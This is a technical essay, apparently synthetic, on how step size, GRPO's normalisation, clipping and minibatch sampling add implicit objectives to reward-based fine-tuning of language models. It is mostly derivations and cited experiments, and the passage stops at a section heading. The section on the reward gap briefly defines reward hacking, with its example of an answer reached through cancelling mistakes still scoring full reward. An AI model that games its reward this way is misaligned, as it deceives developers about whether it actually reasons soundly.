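# Implicit objectives from optimiser dynamics in reward-based fine-tuning of language models

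## Reward-based fine-tuning and what counts as an implicit objective

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, and many then train it further with reward-based fine-tuning. In this second stage, the model generates responses to prompts, a scorer gives each response a number, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that later responses tend to score higher. The scorer may be a rule that checks the final answer to a sum, a separate network that predicts which responses people prefer (a reward model), or another language model acting as judge.

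The developer specifies a function for the algorithm to maximise, called the stated objective. The algorithm works in finite steps, on a limited sample of responses, usually with an optimiser that rescales gradients and carries over some of the earlier ones. Each of these features can add a systematic push on the parameters that is not in the gradient of the stated objective. Such a push is an implicit term. If the push is the gradient of some function, that function is an implicit objective, and training behaves roughly as though the developer had added it to the stated one. Researchers worked out most of the mathematics for supervised learning, where a model learns from fixed examples with known answers, so for each result it matters whether anyone has shown that it holds for reward-based training or only argued that it should.

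### From a reward to a gradient

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\theta$ for the parameters. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Optimisation researchers usually minimise a loss, so we define $L = -J$. Developers often add an explicit penalty for moving away from a reference model (the KL penalty). This penalty is then part of the stated objective too, but we omit it from the formulas for now.

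Nobody can compute $J$ exactly, since that would mean scoring every possible response. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual way round this: run the current policy, estimate the gradient from what happens, and take a step uphill. The estimate rests on the policy gradient,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,].$$

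The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The baseline $b(x)$ is any number that doesn't depend on the response. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ therefore averages to zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Without one, if all rewards were between 90 and 100, the updates would push up the probability of every sampled response. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

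### One GRPO update, in numbers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO removes that network and instead compares responses to the same prompt with one another.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The current policy first writes a group of responses, say four. The scorer then gives 1 for a final answer of 408 and 0 for anything else. One response is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The algorithm subtracts the group mean, 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Next it divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, and the advantages come out at about 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a response receives the advantage of the whole response. Leaving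 aside the averaging over response length, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\big[\,1.73\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - 0.58\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x) - 0.58\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x) - 0.58\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_4 \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

Some code divides by $G-1$ rather than the group size $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on this convention, the group size and how varied the rewards are. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, their differences from the group mean are zero and the prompt contributes nothing (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The group mean also includes each response's own reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this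 shrinks the average update to $(G-1)/G$ of the true gradient, or three quarters for a group of four, without changing its direction.

The algorithm may take several steps on the same four responses. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated them, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to move the token's probability further once that ratio leaves a set range. In the original run, *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, a step size of one millionth and one update per round of sampling.

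### Three gaps between intention and outcome

Suppose a fine-tuned model turns out differently from what the developer wanted. There are three quite different places to look for the cause.

**The reward gap** is the difference between the intended objective and the stated one. In mathematics the reward is often, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, just 1 or 0 for whether the final answer is correct. Even if the developer wants sound reasoning, a response that reaches the correct answer, 408, through two mistakes that cancel out will get the full reward. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve the intended objective. A better optimiser doesn't prevent this and may well find the loophole faster.

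**The coding gap** lies between the stated objective and the loss that the code actually computes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a good case because the consequence can be worked out. Take a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a large group the average update is close to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, \big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

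This agrees with *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), which finds that GRPO does gradient ascent on something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, while the plain policy gradient with undivided rewards does so on $p$. A prompt that the policy solves half the time gets a weight of 2, and one that it solves 5% of the time gets about 4.6. A policy that answered everything correctly would maximise both functions, so the difference matters only before the policy reaches that point, or when getting better at some prompts means getting worse at others. The division is not obviously a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a proposal to drop it and adds that dropping it gives less weight to prompts with a few correct answers among many failures, which may be the ones worth learning from.

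**The optimiser gap** lies between the coded loss and what finite, noisy, preconditioned steps do to the parameters. "Preconditioned" means the optimiser rescales the gradient before using it, as Adam does separately for each parameter. Vanishingly small steps along exact, unrescaled gradients would close this gap without changing the other two. It is the main subject here and the hardest of the three to see, because it isn't written anywhere in the code.

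The reward, the loss and the optimiser can each produce the same symptom. If responses grow longer during training, the judge may score long answers higher, the code may average over tokens in a way that favours length, or the optimiser may have drifted. The fix is to change the reward in the first case, the loss in the second, and the step size, batch or optimiser in the third. Clipping belongs partly to the loss and partly to the optimiser's dynamics, because the developer codes it deliberately but it acts only after training steps have moved the policy away from its old probabilities.

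### Gradient flow, and why real steps leave it

To say what the optimiser adds, one needs a picture of training without it. The usual choice is gradient flow, the continuous path

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta),$$

along which the parameters turn downhill at every instant. Gradient descent is a crude way to trace this path. It reads the slope once, walks in a straight line for a distance set by the step size, and only then reads the slope again. Wherever the slope changes along the way, the step ends up beside the path. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, give the size of the error after one step as order $h^2$, where $h$ is the step size. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, calls the discrepancy discretisation drift.

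The one-parameter loss $L = \theta^2/2$ illustrates the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow. From $\theta = 1$, gradient flow reaches $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.9048$ after a time of 0.1. One gradient step of size 0.1 reaches 0.9, which is 0.0048 too far. Two steps of size 0.05 reach 0.9025, an error of 0.0023. Halving the step size cuts the error of each step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error over the same stretch of training falls by about half.

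With large steps, gradient descent can diverge even where gradient flow converges to the minimum. On the same loss, a step size of 2.5 takes the parameter from 1 to −1.5 and then to 2.25, further from the minimum each time. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* that gradient flow cannot account for anything that depends on the step size, because the step size does not appear in it.

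Measuring this drift requires comparing each step with the gradient flow. Comparing a plain gradient step with the negative gradient at its starting point shows no drift, because the step is exactly that gradient times the step size. In experiments on small classifiers, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, traced the flow with a much finer numerical method and compared each real step with it. To first order, the systematic part of the difference is a gradient-norm penalty, which favours regions where the loss is less steep.

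All of this carries over to rewards when gradients are exact and $L = -J$ is smooth, since $J$ is a function of the parameters like any other. Sampling complicates matters because each step changes the policy, and so changes which responses appear in the next sample, whereas a supervised learner draws from a fixed dataset.

### Three tests for an implicit term

**Does the effect shrink as the step size goes to zero?** The total amount of training must stay fixed, so halving the step size means doubling the number of steps. This should roughly halve an effect of finite steps, as in the example above, but leave GRPO's arcsine weighting unchanged. The test has two weaknesses. In reward-based training, the extra steps usually bring fresh responses, which also average out sampling noise, so a shrinking effect could come from either source. Adam also keeps rescaling its gradients however small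 the steps become, so part of the optimiser gap remains in the limit. Adam needed a separate analysis, which *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) provides.

One test of an implicit objective is whether it persists when the reward carries no information. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) define a random reward as a fair coin flip, 1 or 0, independent of both prompt and response. They prove that GRPO's advantages are then symmetric around zero, so an update is as likely to raise a response's probability as to lower it, and the plain policy gradient averages to zero. If the model still changes in the same direction across runs, the reward cannot be the cause. A standard first-order formula predicts that under such rewards the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, should stay constant. Chen and colleagues saw it change, which they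 attribute mainly to clipping, which the formula leaves out.

A positive result here is strong evidence, but a negative result is only weak evidence because some implicit terms may work by distorting a real reward signal, which coin-flip rewards don't contain.

If a push with components $F_1, F_2, \dots$ is the gradient of a smooth function, then $\partial F_1/\partial\theta_2 = \partial F_2/\partial\theta_1$, and likewise for every other pair. The push $(-\theta_2, \theta_1)$ is not a gradient, because the left side is −1 and the right side is 1. This push moves the parameters in a circle, and a function with this gradient would have to increase all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

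Updates in common use can fail as well. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, looked at reinforcement learning with a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. Many implementations apply the discount in one place and leave it out in another where the theory requires it. In an example with two decisions and one parameter for each, the resulting average update is

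$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a parameter into a probability. The two cross-derivatives differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive everywhere when $\gamma$ is below 1. So no function has this update as its gradient, not even in a small neighbourhood. With $\gamma = 1$ the problem disappears. The example therefore has little direct force for fine-tuning on a single undiscounted score per response, but the symmetry check applies to any update.

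An update rule that passes the check can still produce a bad policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, exact average updates move the policy towards the worst possible returns, both with and without discounting. The policy has only one parameter, and in one dimension every continuous update is the gradient of some function. Here that function, the implicit objective, is −2 times the probability of the better action, so maximising it makes the better action less likely.

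The corrections for finite steps can also fail the check. For plain gradient descent on a single loss, the first correction is a gradient, but Rosca and colleagues later built a more accurate flow that is generally not a gradient. When two networks learn at once, each with its own loss, even the first correction can fail. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, found modified losses for the cases where the two losses were identical or exactly opposed. In other games, as Rosca and Deisenroth point out, the terms by which one network's steps affect the other's cannot always be written as gradients. By analogy, fine-tuning that keeps retraining the reward model alongside the policy, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its iterative version, may have the same problem.

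Rosca and Deisenroth offer a way to recover a function by letting the correction depend on the parameters' values before the step. This function changes at every iteration, so it is an objective only in a weak sense. Where no lasting function exists, the correction is still a bias, and one can measure its direction and size and subtract it from the update. But there is no quantity that it steadily raises or lowers, so there is nothing to compare with the intended objective.

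Failing to find a function is weaker evidence than failing the symmetry check. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 small digit classifiers, most of them with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then tested whether a penalty on squared weights could account for the effect. The penalty explained only a small share of the leftover gradient, and networks retrained with it in place of dropout did not match the originals' test performance. These results rule out the simplest candidate, but some other function might still fit.

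"Objective" here means a push on parameters. For example, weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each step, so under plain gradient descent it has the objective of lowering the sum of squared weights. The finished network doesn't have to represent small weights as a goal. An implicit objective could conceivably help produce a model that does represent a goal and plans towards it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

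## How a finite step size adds a gradient-norm penalty

The errors that carry gradient descent off the path of gradient flow have a pattern. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent on a loss $L$ stays closer to the gradient flow of a different loss,

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{h}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the step size. The derivation takes a few lines and needs only a smooth loss and exact gradients.

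### Matching a step to a flow

From a point $\theta$, one step of gradient descent lands at $\theta - h\nabla L$. Now let gradient flow run from the same point for a time $h$. Its velocity is $-\nabla L$. Its acceleration is the rate at which $-\nabla L$ changes along the path, which works out as $H\nabla L$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. So the flow reaches

$$\theta - h\nabla L + \frac{h^2}{2} H\nabla L + O(h^3).$$

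The last explicit term is missing from the gradient step. Backward error analysis leaves the step alone and changes the flow until it passes through the point where the step lands. Add an unknown correction $f_1$ to the velocity:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L + h f_1.$$

Over a time $h$ the correction moves the parameters by $h^2 f_1$, and its influence on the acceleration only shows up at order $h^3$. The new flow therefore reaches

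$$\theta - h\nabla L + h^2\Big(f_1 + \frac{1}{2}H\nabla L\Big) + O(h^3),$$

which agrees with the step up to order $h^2$ if $f_1 = -\frac{1}{2}H\nabla L$.

This correction is a gradient. By the chain rule, $\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2 = 2H\nabla L$, so $f_1 = -\frac{1}{4}\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, and the corrected flow is gradient flow on $\tilde L$. After one step, it differs from gradient descent by order $h^3$, compared with $h^2$ for the original flow. In the earlier example, with $L = \theta^2/2$, $\theta = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, gradient flow reached 0.9048 and the gradient descent step reached 0.9. The modified loss is $(1 + h/2)\,\theta^2/2$, and its flow reaches $e^{-0.105} \approx 0.9003$, removing more than 90% of the error.

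The gradient of the modified loss is $(I + \frac{h}{2}H)\nabla L$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It is zero wherever $\nabla L$ is zero, so the penalty can't move training out of a local minimum, as Barrett and Dherin point out. But the penalty does change the path training takes, which matters when there are many minima it could reach.

### What Barrett and Dherin measured

Their smallest experiment has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and one training example. The model multiplies its input by $ab$, the input is 1 and the target is 0.6, so the loss is $(0.6 - ab)^2/2$. Every pair with $ab = 0.6$ fits perfectly. Starting from (2.8, 3.5), gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 stayed close to gradient flow. With a step size of 0.025, it took a longer path and reached a different perfect fit with a smaller $a^2 + b^2$, where the loss surface is flatter. Gradient flow on the modified loss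 tracked this second run better than gradient flow on the original loss did.

Gradient flow keeps $b^2 - a^2$ constant, at 4.41 from this start, and so ends with $a^2 + b^2$ at about 4.6. A finite step multiplies $b^2 - a^2$ by $1 - h^2(0.6 - ab)^2$. At a step size of 0.025, the first step reduces this difference by about 5% and later steps reduce it by less, so training ends with $a^2 + b^2$ at about 4.2. The flattest perfect fit has $a^2 + b^2 = 1.2$, so finite steps move the endpoint in the predicted direction, but only a small part of the way to that fit.

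Barrett and Dherin then trained five-layer networks to classify handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They kept the networks that fitted the training data perfectly and compared them at the point in training when each had its highest test accuracy. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, and they lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise to every parameter. A larger image classifier, ResNet-18, showed the same trends for step size, gradients and accuracy, and the digit results held for full-batch training and for other stopping rules. As a control, they added the penalty to the ResNet's loss explicitly, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%.

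These trends are consistent with the theory, but other effects of step size could also explain them. A larger step size also amplifies sampling noise and, as explained below, limits how sharply curved a region training can settle in. One of their plots also shows smaller gradients in larger networks, but it plots the squared gradient averaged over parameters, which can fall simply because there are more parameters. A more direct test compares whole training paths with the modified flow. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) did this for neural networks in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They found that the modified flow was only slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow while training was stable, and that it failed in the unstable regime, where most of the discrepancy between plain gradient flow and actual training arises.

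### A policy with two answers

For rewards, put $L = -J$. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then follows, to this order, the gradient of

$$\tilde J = J - \frac{h}{4}\|\nabla J\|^2.$$

Suppose a policy can give just two answers to a prompt, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. A single parameter $t$, the logit, sets the probability of the right answer, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The expected reward is $J = p$. Its first derivative with respect to $t$ is $p(1-p)$, and its second derivative is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Putting these into the formula gives the modified gradient

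$$\frac{d\tilde J}{dt} = p(1-p) - \frac{h}{2}\,p^2(1-p)^2(1-2p).$$

With $h = 1$, this is 0.0868 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.0932 at $p = 0.9$. The ordinary gradient is 0.09 at both.

The asymmetry arises because the slope changes as the policy moves, while a single step uses only the initial slope. At $p = 0.1$, the slope increases as the right answer becomes more likely, so gradient flow raises the logit by 0.0934 in one unit of time, compared with 0.09 for a single step. At $p = 0.9$, the slope decreases, so the flow raises the logit by only 0.0869, while the step still raises it by 0.09.

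The penalty, $\frac{h}{4}p^2(1-p)^2$, is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the policy is always right or always wrong. It pushes the policy towards the wrong answer when $p$ is below 0.5 and towards the right one when $p$ is above 0.5. This push is too small to reverse learning at any reasonable step size. With $h = 1$, the correction never exceeds 4.8% of the gradient.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the penalty, but the penalty still vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In a large group, the average update is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with respect to the logit. At $p = 0.1$ and step size $h = 1$, the finite-step correction is 6% of the gradient, compared with 3.6% without the division.

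### Small gradients without good solutions

In supervised training, a small gradient usually means the model is already close to the correct answer. If a developer trains the same two-answer policy directly on the correct answer by minimising $-\log p$, the size of the gradient is $1 - p$, which is large when the policy is wrong and vanishes only as it becomes right.

| Probability of the right answer | Reward gradient | Modified reward gradient, $h = 1$ | Size of supervised gradient |
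|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.0900 | 0.0868 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.0900 | 0.0932 | 0.100 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |

A policy that almost never finds the right answer has the same reward gradient as one that almost always does. Barrett and Dherin's argument that small gradients accompany good solutions assumes that networks already fit their training data, and a policy stuck at a success probability of $p = 0.001$ is far from that condition.

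The two-answer gradient, $p(1-p)$, is exactly the variance of the reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. For a single prompt $x$,

$$\|\nabla J(x)\| \le 6\,N\,\gamma\;\mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3},$$

where $N$ is the response length in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can move the model's logits, and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. When all the likely responses score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, whether that score is excellent or terrible.

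A simplified case, in which each response $y$ has its own logit, shows why. The gradient for that logit is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$, the response's probability times its advantage. The squares of these gradients sum to at most $\sum_y \pi(y)(r(y)-J)^2$, because $\pi(y)^2 \le \pi(y)$. This bound is the reward variance, so the gradient norm can't exceed the reward's standard deviation. A response with a much better reward adds little to the gradient if its probability is tiny, even when the algorithm computes the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. PPO has a similar bound with an extra term, which is zero at the start of each round of updates.

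Razin and colleagues looked for this in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation tasks, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the tasks had many prompts where the average reward was low and barely varied between responses. One of these three was NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so for many prompts nearly every response scored badly. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the correlation between the initial spread in reward and how much fine-tuning changed the average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

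Poor exploration could also explain that result, because the model might never have sampled a good answer. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute exact gradients without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then gave a reward of 1 for one label and −1 for all the others. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the model had learned to give. Supervised training learned these examples quickly, but reward-based training made very slow progress on them.

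Larger steps didn't help PPO on NarrativeQA. The default step size of 0.000002 gave an average training reward of 0.101, while step sizes ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. Supervised fine-tuning before PPO gave 0.537. The researchers expected larger steps not to help, since they scale up every prompt's contribution and leave those of the flat prompts just as small relative to the others. Their models were small and their rewards did not come from human feedback, so the severity may differ in current training runs. The bound holds for any model that uses softmax to turn logits into probabilities.

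Vanishing gradients come from the stated objective and would remain if the step size went to zero. They matter here because they occur where the reward varies little across responses, for whatever reason, and the gradient-norm penalty favours such regions. Someone watching a run should therefore read a falling gradient norm together with the average reward and its spread.

The policy can also stall near a mediocre answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simple class of policies, this can last arbitrarily long under exact gradient flow. For example, three responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and initial probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5 give an expected reward of 0.255. If each response has its own logit, the best one's logit initially rises at a rate of $0.01 \times 0.745 \approx 0.007$ and the mediocre one's at $0.49 \times 0.245 \approx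 0.12$, about sixteen times as fast. Once the mediocre response has nearly all the probability, the reward hardly varies, so the gradient is small again.

### How large is the correction?

The finite-step correction to the gradient is $\frac{h}{2}H\nabla L$. If $\lambda$ is the largest curvature, meaning the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$, then

$$\frac{\text{length of the correction}}{\text{length of the gradient}} \le \frac{h\lambda}{2}.$$

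This is an upper bound. The correction is smaller when the gradient points mostly along directions in which the loss curves gently.

Reward-based fine-tuning uses very small step sizes. *DeepSeekMath* used one millionth. For plain gradient steps of that size, the correction could reach 1% only if the largest curvature were at least 20,000, and 10% only if it were at least 200,000. At Razin and colleagues' default of two millionths, both thresholds are half as high. Shang and colleagues cite the small step sizes in this kind of training as their reason for studying gradient flow, which is a sensible approximation if the curvature is small enough to keep the correction small.

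The correction may not be negligible even at a step size of one millionth, because a language model can change one logit through many parameters at once. Suppose the logit in the two-answer example depends roughly linearly on the model's parameters, and its gradient with respect to them has length $g$. A step size of $h$ on the parameters then moves the logit as far as a step size of $hg^2$ on the logit itself. At $p = 0.1$ and $h$ of one millionth, the correction reaches 1% when $g$ is about 530. Measurements would be needed to determine whether real prompts have values like these.

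The most useful thing to measure is the ratio itself, $\frac{h}{2}\|H\nabla J\|/\|\nabla J\|$, rather than the upper bound. Automatic differentiation can compute $H$ times a vector without ever writing out $H$, which would be far too large to store. The Hessian must be that of the full stated objective, including any KL penalty. For the reward part, it is

$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\big[A\,(\nabla^2\log\pi + \nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^\top)\big],$$

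where $A$ is the advantage.

Policy-gradient code often fixes the sampled responses and differentiates $A\log\pi$. This gives the right gradient, but differentiating a second time leaves out the product term in the formula. For the two-answer policy, this would give a curvature of exactly zero, whereas the true value at $p = 0.1$ is 0.072. The second derivative of the advantage times the probability ratio of the whole response is correct at the parameters used to draw the samples. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token, so it still misses the products between different tokens.

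Most of these runs also use Adam, so the relevant curvature is the curvature after Adam's rescaling, and the thresholds above don't apply directly.

### Where the expansion fails

The derivation kept only the first correction. The full series of corrections generally diverges, but Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem that, below a certain step size, cutting the series off at the right place gives a flow extremely close to the actual steps. They could not calculate that step size for real networks, but they judged from their experiments that the range below it overlaps substantially with the step sizes people normally use.

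The bound on the correction gives a rough warning sign, because it allows a correction as large as the gradient itself when the curvature reaches $2/h$, where gradient descent also becomes unstable. On a one-parameter quadratic loss with curvature $S$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - hS$, so the jumps grow when $hS$ exceeds 2. If $hS$ is 1.5, the step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. The modified flow predicts 7% of the original distance on the same side. No ordinary flow in one dimension could reproduce the overshoot, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where it stops.

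Neural networks often train right at this limit. Cohen and colleagues describe a small vision transformer trained to classify images by full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they call the sharpness, rose until it reached $2/h = 200$ at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate more and more widely, and the loss went up. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness dropped back below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle repeated. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

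The explanation requires one more term in the expansion. Let $\bar\theta$ be the centre of the oscillation, $u$ the direction of greatest curvature and $x$ the current displacement along it. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta) + xSu + \frac{x^2}{2}\nabla S,$$

where $S$ is now the sharpness at $\bar\theta$. The middle term drives the swings back and forth. The last term has the same sign on both sides of a swing, because $x$ is squared, so every step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. Large swings reduce the sharpness quickly, and this calms the swings.

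Cohen and colleagues average over these oscillations. The middle term cancels, which leaves what they call the central flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\Big[\nabla L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S\Big].$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. Its value follows from the requirement that the sharpness stay at $2/h$ while the loss gradient alone would raise it:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

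The angle brackets denote the inner product. When the sharpness is below $2/h$, the extra term disappears and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. When several directions reach this limit at once, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$.

A toy loss from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows the balance:

$$L(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}(y + x)x^2 - 0.01\,(x + y).$$

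Along the valley floor at $x = 0$, the sharpness is $y$, and the second term of the loss pushes $y$ up. With a step size of 0.3, $x$ begins to oscillate when $y$ reaches $2/0.3 \approx 6.7$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $y$ is $x^2/2 - 0.01$, so $y$ stops rising once $x^2$ averages 0.02, which is also the value given by the formula for $\sigma^2$. Under gradient flow, $y$ would keep rising.

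The implicit term at the edge of stability is quite different from Barrett and Dherin's, which penalises the gradient norm with a fixed coefficient of $h/4$. The central flow's extra term acts on the sharpness, and its strength varies to keep the sharpness at most $2/h$. In effect, the loss is minimised subject to that constraint, which becomes tighter as the step size grows.

The experimental support is good for supervised, full-batch training. In the vision transformer run, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent and predicted the size of the oscillations, while gradient flow drifted far away. The mathematical support is less complete, because Cohen and colleagues derived the flow informally. Berthier identified a limit in which gradient descent should converge to the central flow, where the walls of the valley are very steep compared with the slope along its floor. His derivation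 is not a proof either, and it assumes that the limiting path stays within the stable region. He mentions artificial examples where this assumption fails and the central flow gives the wrong answer.

The central flow's averaging also smooths out the overshoot and damped swings of the sharpness. *Edge Flow* (2026) describes an alternative that reproduces them by using a separate equation for the size of the oscillations. On a convolutional network, both flows followed gradient descent well, but they were closer to each other than to the parameters gradient descent actually produced.

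### Carrying the result over to PPO and GRPO

All the experiments on the modified flow and the central flow described above used supervised losses or toy functions. The algebra carries over to a policy gradient with exact expectations, and to GRPO with very large groups and one update per batch of responses, where the arcsine objective replaces $J$. The analysis is harder when the algorithm takes several steps on the same responses. The later steps follow a loss that depends on the old policy and changes every round, and clipping makes that loss non-differentiable at some points, where a Taylor expansion doesn't apply. Sampling adds further corrections, as mini-batches do in supervised training.

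A non-exhaustive search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no backward error analysis of PPO or GRPO. Researchers are still extending the method to new settings. For example, *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to data points that are linked to one another rather than independent. In language-model post-training, *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) derives an implicit regulariser that comes from approximating a normalising constant, not from the step size.

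The closest result for PPO is in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026), which treats the repeated steps on old responses as biased policy-gradient steps and bounds the bias. The analysis indicates that the extra steps can improve learning despite the bias. The paper describes the constants in its bounds as huge, so a developer can't use them to estimate the bias in a given run. It leaves variants of GRPO to future work.

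## What sampling noise and update order add

The derivation of the gradient-norm penalty assumed exact gradients. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small sample (a mini-batch), so the estimate has a random error. Whether these errors cancel over many steps depends on how the error in one step relates to the error in the next, which in turn depends on how the training code draws and orders its samples.

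### Shuffled mini-batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed the usual supervised set-up. The code shuffles a fixed dataset, splits it into $m$ mini-batches and takes one step on each, which completes one pass through the data, or epoch. Mini-batch $k$ has loss $L_k$, with gradient $g_k$ and Hessian $H_k$. The full loss $L$ is the average of the $L_k$, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$.

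The first step moves the parameters by $-hg_1$, so the second step uses roughly $g_2 - hH_2g_1$ instead of $g_2$. Every later step picks up a similar correction from each step before it. After a full epoch,

$$\theta_m = \theta_0 - h\sum_j g_j + h^2\sum_j\sum_{k<j} H_j g_k + O(m^3h^3).$$

The first sum is $mg$ whatever the order, but the second depends on which mini-batches came first. Over all possible orders, $k$ comes before $j$ half the time, so the second-order term averages

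$$\frac{h^2}{2}\sum_{j\neq k} H_j g_k = \frac{h^2}{2}\Big(m^2 Hg - \sum_j H_j g_j\Big).$$

Over the same stretch of training, gradient flow on $L$ reaches $\theta_0 - mhg + \frac{m^2h^2}{2}Hg$ to this order, which already contains the $m^2Hg$ term. The difference is the last sum, and it arises because no mini-batch ever comes after itself. Since $2H_jg_j = \nabla\|g_j\|^2$, dividing by the elapsed time $mh$ gives the modified loss

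$$\tilde L = L + \frac{h}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \|g_j\|^2.$$

The penalty is now on the mean squared norm of the mini-batch gradients, which splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\|g_j\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j\|g_j - g\|^2.$$

The first part is Barrett and Dherin's penalty, and the second penalises the variance of the mini-batch gradients. If a mini-batch contains $B$ examples from a much larger dataset, this variance is about $\Gamma/B$, where $\Gamma$ is the variance of single-example gradients. The variance penalty is therefore about $\frac{h}{4B}\Gamma$, which grows with the ratio of step size $h$ to batch size $B$.

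Unlike Barrett and Dherin's penalty, the variance penalty can move the minima, because the gradients of individual examples can differ even where their average is zero. It does not move a minimum where the model fits every example perfectly, since each example's gradient is zero there.

### Tests on supervised models

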